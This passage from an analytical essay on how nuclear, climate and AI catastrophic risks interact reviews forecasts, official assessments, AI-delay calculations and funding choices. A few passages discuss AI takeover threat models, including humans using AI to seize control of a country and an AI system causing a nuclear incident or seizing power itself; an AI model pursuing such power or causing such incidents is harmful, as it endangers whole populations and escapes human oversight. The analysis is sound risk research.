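A simple example suggests that the limit on recovery, which the modeller sets in advance, may matter more than the multiplier. An economy of size 100 that shrinks by 3% a year for twenty years ends at 54. Multiplying the yearly loss by 1.3 lowers that to 45. If the economy instead shrinks at the original rate for ten years and then grows by 3% a year for ten, it ends at 99.

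Neither assumption is a finding. The study gives no evidence that disasters multiply one another's damage by 1.1 to 1.3, so it can show only what would follow if they did, not that they compound. It fairly describes its results as "if-then conditions" rather than predictions, but its conclusion about extinction is still too strong, because the study doesn't model deaths and an economy can shrink enormously without everyone dying.

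The results also depend on when each disaster happens. The AI scenario changes abruptly around 2050, close to the worst years of the climate and war scenarios. The forecasts Halstead quoted put very powerful AI about ten years earlier. If the AI shock came in 2035 and the world recovered in the usual 25 years, much of the recovery would happen before the drought the study places in 2055.

Four of the 19 indicators concern government and regulation, and the stories include failing institutions. But the model doesn't simulate how leaders respond to crises. The disasters happen on dates set in advance, so the outcome would be the same under a cautious president as under a reckless one. Researchers could compare the early years of each scenario with real data on growth and trade. A good match would show that the trends had been projected well, but it wouldn't test the assumptions about disasters.

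### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can take leaders into account even when a model has no variable for them. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The participants spent several months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports their median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

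| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. An effect like the 4% increase in the worked chain would be too small to detect when estimates differ by that much.

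The totals don't show whether the forecasters expected risks to compound. As calculated earlier, correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, and one catastrophe triggering another leaves that chance unchanged. The tournament's organisers would have needed to ask how likely two catastrophes were to happen within the same few years.

A conditional forecast comes closer to the claim about leaders. Forecasters estimate the chance of war if a hardliner is in office (H) and if one isn't, and then

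$$\Pr(\text{war}) = \Pr(\text{war} \mid H)\Pr(H) + \Pr(\text{war} \mid \text{not } H)\Pr(\text{not } H).$$

This is the formula behind the worked chain, with forecasts in place of invented numbers.

The institute tested a version of the method on AI in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events in the next few years would most change their minds about the danger, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 both if the event happened and if it didn't. On average, the questions about events up to 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Researchers could use the same approach to identify which political events, such as the end of a treaty or a leader's removal, would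 most change estimates of nuclear risk.

A conditional forecast doesn't separate cause from correlation. Suppose half of all years are tense, with a 1% risk of war, and half are calm, with a 0.2% risk, whoever governs. Hardliners are in office in 40% of the tense years and 10% of the calm ones. A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at 0.84% under a hardliner and 0.52% under anyone else. The leader has no effect on the risk in this example, and the two forecasts differ only because hardliners govern more often in tense years.

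Close elections could help here too. Forecasters could estimate the risk of war if a hardliner wins by a thousand votes and if she loses by a thousand. Any difference between the two estimates would still be opinion, but mostly opinion about what the leader would do, which is the relevant question.

Forecasts are easier to test than diagrams and scenarios because some of them can be checked within a few years. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but forecasters who were more accurate in the short term were neither more nor less worried about the long-term danger. The short-term results therefore couldn't show which group to believe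 about 2100.

### What official assessments include

Governments need risk assessments that many departments can use, and usually organise them by hazard. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, examined six threats for the US government under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It summarised what was known about each threat's causes and uncertainties, and whether the risk was likely to change over the next decade. It estimated likelihood and consequences only where it thought this feasible.

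This caution avoids false precision, and the common format makes it easier to compare an asteroid with a pandemic. But a format with one entry per hazard is poorly suited to a danger like leadership. A reckless president could be listed as a cause under nuclear war, AI and climate change without appearing to be the most important cause of any of them. Listing causes separately for each hazard also doesn't show how much a change of leader would alter all three.

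In Berlin in October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented a larger assessment of global threats to health in the 21st century. It compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that people could lose to illness, disability or early death between 2025 and 2100. According to Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, the commission covered 204 countries and territories and estimated the losses from each threat in a best and a worst case.

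The commission puts nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of its pyramid because it thinks only these two threats could cause extinction. The other fifteen include climate change, conventional war, natural pandemics, smoking and poor mental health. Each could take away more than a billion years of healthy life, as Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future* reports. An editorial published with the findings said the goal was to encourage action rather than rank the threats, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

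The figures would make a strange ranking anyway, since the potential loss from malicious AI, about 10.4 billion healthy years, is roughly the same as from obesity. If eight billion people died and each lost forty years, the loss would be 320 billion years, about thirty times as much, so the AI figure can't be the harm from extinction. It presumably reflects a low probability of an enormous loss, smaller disasters, or both. The evidence for it is also much weaker than for the obesity figure, because nobody has yet used AI to cause a global disaster.

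Comparing the best and worst cases can also overstate the benefit of cutting emissions. Asianet Newsable reports that limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save about 1.89 billion healthy years. The 4.4°C figure is the IPCC's central estimate for the highest emissions scenario, which the world is not following. Cutting emissions from their present path would probably save fewer healthy years, although feedbacks or political breakdown could raise the number.

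Christopher Murray, who co-chairs the commission, says all 17 threats are interconnected, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. Benton says the commission criticises governments for tackling major problems one by one. But the published totals are for individual threats, so they don't measure how much worse two threats would be together. For example, comparing a best and a worst case for climate change doesn't measure how many of the lost years would depend on a war also happening.

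The two totals could also overlap. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission lists nuclear weapons among the ways people could misuse AI, and lists AI's use of nuclear weapons among the possible causes of nuclear war. Unless the commission counted a nuclear war involving AI in only one total, adding the two would count the same deaths twice.

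Health researchers know how to correct for some overlaps between risks. Obesity kills partly by raising blood pressure, so the Global Burden of Disease study, which supplied the commission's data, estimates how much of obesity's harm comes through blood pressure and counts that share only once when it combines the two risks. Researchers can make this estimate because they have followed the health of very large numbers of people, but they have no comparable data on AI systems causing nuclear wars.

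The commission treats leadership mainly as part of the response to the threats. CNN reports that the commission names eight factors that will shape how societies deal with them, including trust and collaborative global leadership. This approach covers leaders who fail to cooperate, but not a leader who starts the disaster.

The commission plans to update its assessment every year, so its forecasts for obesity and smoking can soon be checked against new data. For nuclear war, the closest equivalent is the record of near misses. Common Dreams reports that the commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years. If each had a one in 100 chance of ending in war (another invented figure), the yearly risk was about a third of a percent. Close calls are common enough to compare under different leaders, but governments keep many of them secret, and 21 is a small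 number to divide among the leaders of nine countries.

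## Does combined analysis change priorities?

Combined analysis matters to governments and charities only if it changes how they should rank nuclear, climate and AI risks, which remedy they should choose for one of them, or when they should act. The fact that the risks compound is not by itself a reason for them to spend their money differently.

### Ranking great-power war against AI

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total at one in six, so war's share is about one in 60. A list of separate existential risks would include asteroids, which Ord puts at about one in a million, but would leave out great-power war because it wouldn't normally destroy humanity's future by itself. He thinks people who worry about extinction tend to admire work on asteroids and overlook efforts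 to ease tension between China and the United States.

Whether to fund work on war before work on AI depends on what the money can achieve. Suppose a peace programme cuts the contribution of great-power war by a tenth. It saves

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 0.17 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A programme that cuts Ord's 10% AI risk by a fiftieth lowers it by 0.20 percentage points, so it looks slightly better than the peace programme, at 0.17. But the peace programme would lower risk by 0.21 points if it cut war's contribution by an eighth, and it would reduce risk more per dollar if the AI programme cost twice as much. Nobody can predict either programme's success accurately enough to separate 0.17 from 0.20. Ord's estimates are a good reason to consider both programmes, but they can't show which should get additional funding.

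Climate change also moves up the list, though not to the top. Ord guessed that removing it would lower total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, up to ten times his estimate of its direct risk. Most of that reduction would have to come from its effect on the largest risks. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and such warming made a natural pandemic ten times as likely to end humanity's prospects, this would add less than 0.005 points, because Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000. If ordinary warming strained governments enough to raise AI risk by a tenth, from Ord's 10% to 11%, it would add a full point. Ord called these figures a rough sketch, and nobody has shown that warming affects AI risk that much.

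### Slowing a decision in a crisis

Hotlines are meant to let leaders explain an accident before a rival mistakes it for an attack, whether the cause is a missile or an AI system. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an intervention.

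Other cases are less encouraging. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials repeatedly tried to reach China's leaders and got no answer. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the two governments reportedly didn't use their hotline. Researchers can't tell how often hotlines prevent wars, partly because governments keep many messages secret. Another reason is that countries whose relations are improving may be more likely both to install a hotline and to settle their disputes peacefully.

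The main nuclear rivals already have hotlines, so money would probably do more good if spent on studying why leaders don't answer them or on making the equipment able to survive a war. Considering AI and nuclear risk together strengthens the case for tougher equipment, because an AI system that caused an incident could also disable the hotline leaders needed to explain it.

Requiring a second person's consent to a nuclear first strike would prevent a leader from launching one on bad judgement alone. This safeguard would directly reduce only nuclear risk, but it would help whether the leader feared a famine, a coup or a rival's AI. The more such pressures a country expects, the more valuable the safeguard becomes. Since 2016, American legislators Ted Lieu and Ed Markey have repeatedly proposed a law barring a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war, but Congress has never passed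 it.

There is little evidence that requiring a second signature on nuclear orders would work, because no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. If the second person refused half of all reckless orders, the danger from such orders would halve. But a president who appointed that person could choose someone unlikely to refuse, so a congressional leader would be a stronger check than a defence secretary. The rule would also have to exempt retaliation, or rivals might doubt that the country could respond to an attack in time.

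### Reducing the pressure beforehand

Food reserves can stop a failed harvest from leading to panic buying, export bans and unrest, whether the cause is a drought, a volcanic eruption or a distant nuclear war. Japan's stored rice seems to have helped end the price spike of 2008. But in July 2023, India banned exports of most ordinary white rice even though its government held about three times its target for stocks. The reserve protected Indian consumers but didn't stop their government from passing the shortage on to other countries.

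Reserves shared between countries might do more to prevent export bans. Southeast Asian countries have one with China, Japan and South Korea, but the members have set aside only 787,000 tonnes of rice for it, roughly what the region eats in a day. No affordable reserve would cover the years of poor harvests after a large nuclear war, but a few months' supply would give farmers time to change crops.

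Courts, legislatures and free elections can stop a reckless leader from acting alone. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and parliament voted to end it within hours. Prosecutors later accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea and create an excuse for martial law. He denied this. If they are right, a leader in political trouble risked a clash with a nuclear-armed state, and parliament couldn't stop him because it didn't know about the flights.

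AI could make these checks more urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. This could happen before any AI system was able to seize power by itself, because humans willing to seize power would already have money, offices and soldiers. More capable AI might not help undo the damage, since those who had seized power would control it. Governments therefore can't put off protecting democratic checks until superintelligence is close.

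Managing refugees' arrival well, as Austria's host towns did, can reduce a backlash and is worth doing for other reasons, but it would probably do little to prevent a catastrophe. In the invented chain from hardship to war, the extra refugees raised the risk of nuclear war by about 1%. On Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, preventing all of that increase would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.001 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the reduction from either the peace or the AI programme. The estimate leaves out a sudden national backlash and any effect of war on AI risk, but either would have to be very large to change the ranking.

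### Whether to delay AI

Slower AI development gives researchers more time to make the technology safe, but it also leaves more time for other things to go wrong. Someone who studies only AI could easily overlook the second effect and conclude that slower is always safer. McAleese (2022) compared the two effects in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower the chance by about one percentage point.

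Waiting also prolongs exposure to what McAleese calls state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. McAleese used Ord's estimates to calculate that these add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

New technologies such as engineered diseases are a stronger reason to speed up AI, because a safe superintelligence might protect people from them. McAleese put their combined risk at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He suggested that speeding up AI might lower total risk if these dangers were greater than the danger from AI or increasing.

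However, the yearly risk matters more here than the total. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is only 0.08% a year. If companies launched superintelligence now, the chance of a good outcome would be 50% on McAleese's estimate. Waiting a year would raise it to 51%, provided no other existential catastrophe happened first. If h is the chance of such a catastrophe during the year, waiting is better when

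$$(1-h) \times 0.51 > 0.50,$$

which means that h must be below about 2%. A risk of 0.08% is far too small to justify hurrying. Even if safety research progressed at a tenth of the speed McAleese assumed, the threshold would be 0.2%.

Rising risks from other technologies would limit how long the delay should last. Suppose these risks start at 0.08% a year and double every five years, reaching about 1.3% after twenty years. By then the AI risk would have fallen to 30%, and waiting another year would be worthwhile only if the other risks stayed below 1.4%. They would pass that level within a year. With these figures, a delay of about twenty years makes sense, but fifty years would be too long.

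McAleese would prefer to avoid the trade-off by slowing all the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. That requires extensive cooperation, which war and severe climate change could destroy. He worries that a suffering society might be "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem", including risky AI.

This indirect danger weakens the case for delay but doesn't overturn it. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut AI risk from 50% to 40%, but a great-power war during those years would restart the race and raise the risk to 60%. If the chance of such a war is 10%, the average AI risk after the delay is 42%, still well below the 50% risk without a delay. The chance of war would have to exceed 50% for the delay to increase AI risk.

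In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies reveal more about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. To last through the 2030s, an agreement would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and perhaps a change of leader in China. The two governments' new dialogue on AI could help them start work on an agreement, but they would also need laws and inspections that a new leader couldn't quietly abandon.

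### Whose lives count

The best length of delay also depends on whether future generations count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy when

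$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or whenever x is below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best choice is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years to test it before release. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Nuclear and climate risks have little effect on this calculation. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, mostly from disease and old age. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%. If such a war killed five billion of the world's eight billion people, the risk of it would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly death rate. Even doubling the death rate shortens Bostrom's recommended pauses only modestly.

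In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of argument for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future people to later work. In 2003 he had shown that if they count fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, because a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs what is lost by waiting. Better models of how the risks interact won't settle how much those people count.

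### Vague, crowded and hard to evaluate

Ord called his own idea of a risk factor "a dangerous observation". Almost anything that helps a society work well, such as better schools, might lower existential risk, so people working on neglected dangers could move to popular causes where they would achieve much less. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, suggested that people might also use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do.

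Crowding is a particular problem with climate change. Ord doubted that one more campaigner would make much difference when a million people were already marching. A listener had suggested that public enthusiasm could make this the best moment to win new climate policies. Ord was open to that, but replied that if success was so close, the existing campaigners might achieve it without more people.

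These doubts are justified for a programme that promises to strengthen democracy or improve relations between great powers. After five years, its funders would have little idea whether they had made a catastrophe less likely. Narrower projects are easier to evaluate. Engineers can test whether a hotline still works after a simulated cyberattack, and economists can check whether countries that share grain reserves impose fewer export bans.

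Such results don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe, but neither does most research on AI safety and arms control. Ord also worried that without the idea of risk factors, people would stay too focused on the separate dangers they each work on. A funder could guard against both mistakes by asking each broad programme which link it would break and what result would count as failure, then comparing the programme with the best direct one at the same cost.

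### Paying for shared benefits

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they care only about people alive today. They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) and get at least a 17% chance that one of them kills five billion people or more within a century. For the average American, that implies about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They assume that the risks are independent, but think a plausible amount of correlation would change the total little.

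On their assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save about 190,000 American lives on average. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the reduction would be worth at least $1.9 trillion to Americans alone. It would be worth just as much if it came partly from lowering the risk of nuclear war and partly from lowering the risk from AI.

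Governments that budget separately for each danger can miss benefits of this kind. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and provides $6 million of benefits by reducing nuclear risk and another $6 million by reducing AI risk. A defence ministry and an AI safety office would each reject it, although it is worth $12 million to the country. A shared budget would solve the problem even if the two risks had no effect on each other.

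No government appears to have reorganised its spending around the combined danger from nuclear war, climate change and AI. The American law that prompted RAND's study of six threats called for assessment and planning, but not a shared budget. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency is a partial model. It uses a levy on energy to pay for reserves of grain, fuel and medical supplies. The system grew out of preparation for war, but the supplies would be just as useful in a drought or after a cyberattack on the power grid.

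Private funders have changed their language more than their budgets. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* treats its three main risks, climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction, as dangers that worsen one another, and calls for reform of global governance to deal with them. AI was not among the three that year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the largest funders in the field, still has separate funds for AI and biosecurity.

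In 2024 Britain set up the Integrated Security Fund, with a budget of about £1 billion, to pay for national security work that crosses departmental boundaries. Ministers didn't create it for global catastrophes, but a similar fund could pay for a hotline that both the defence ministry and the AI safety office needed.
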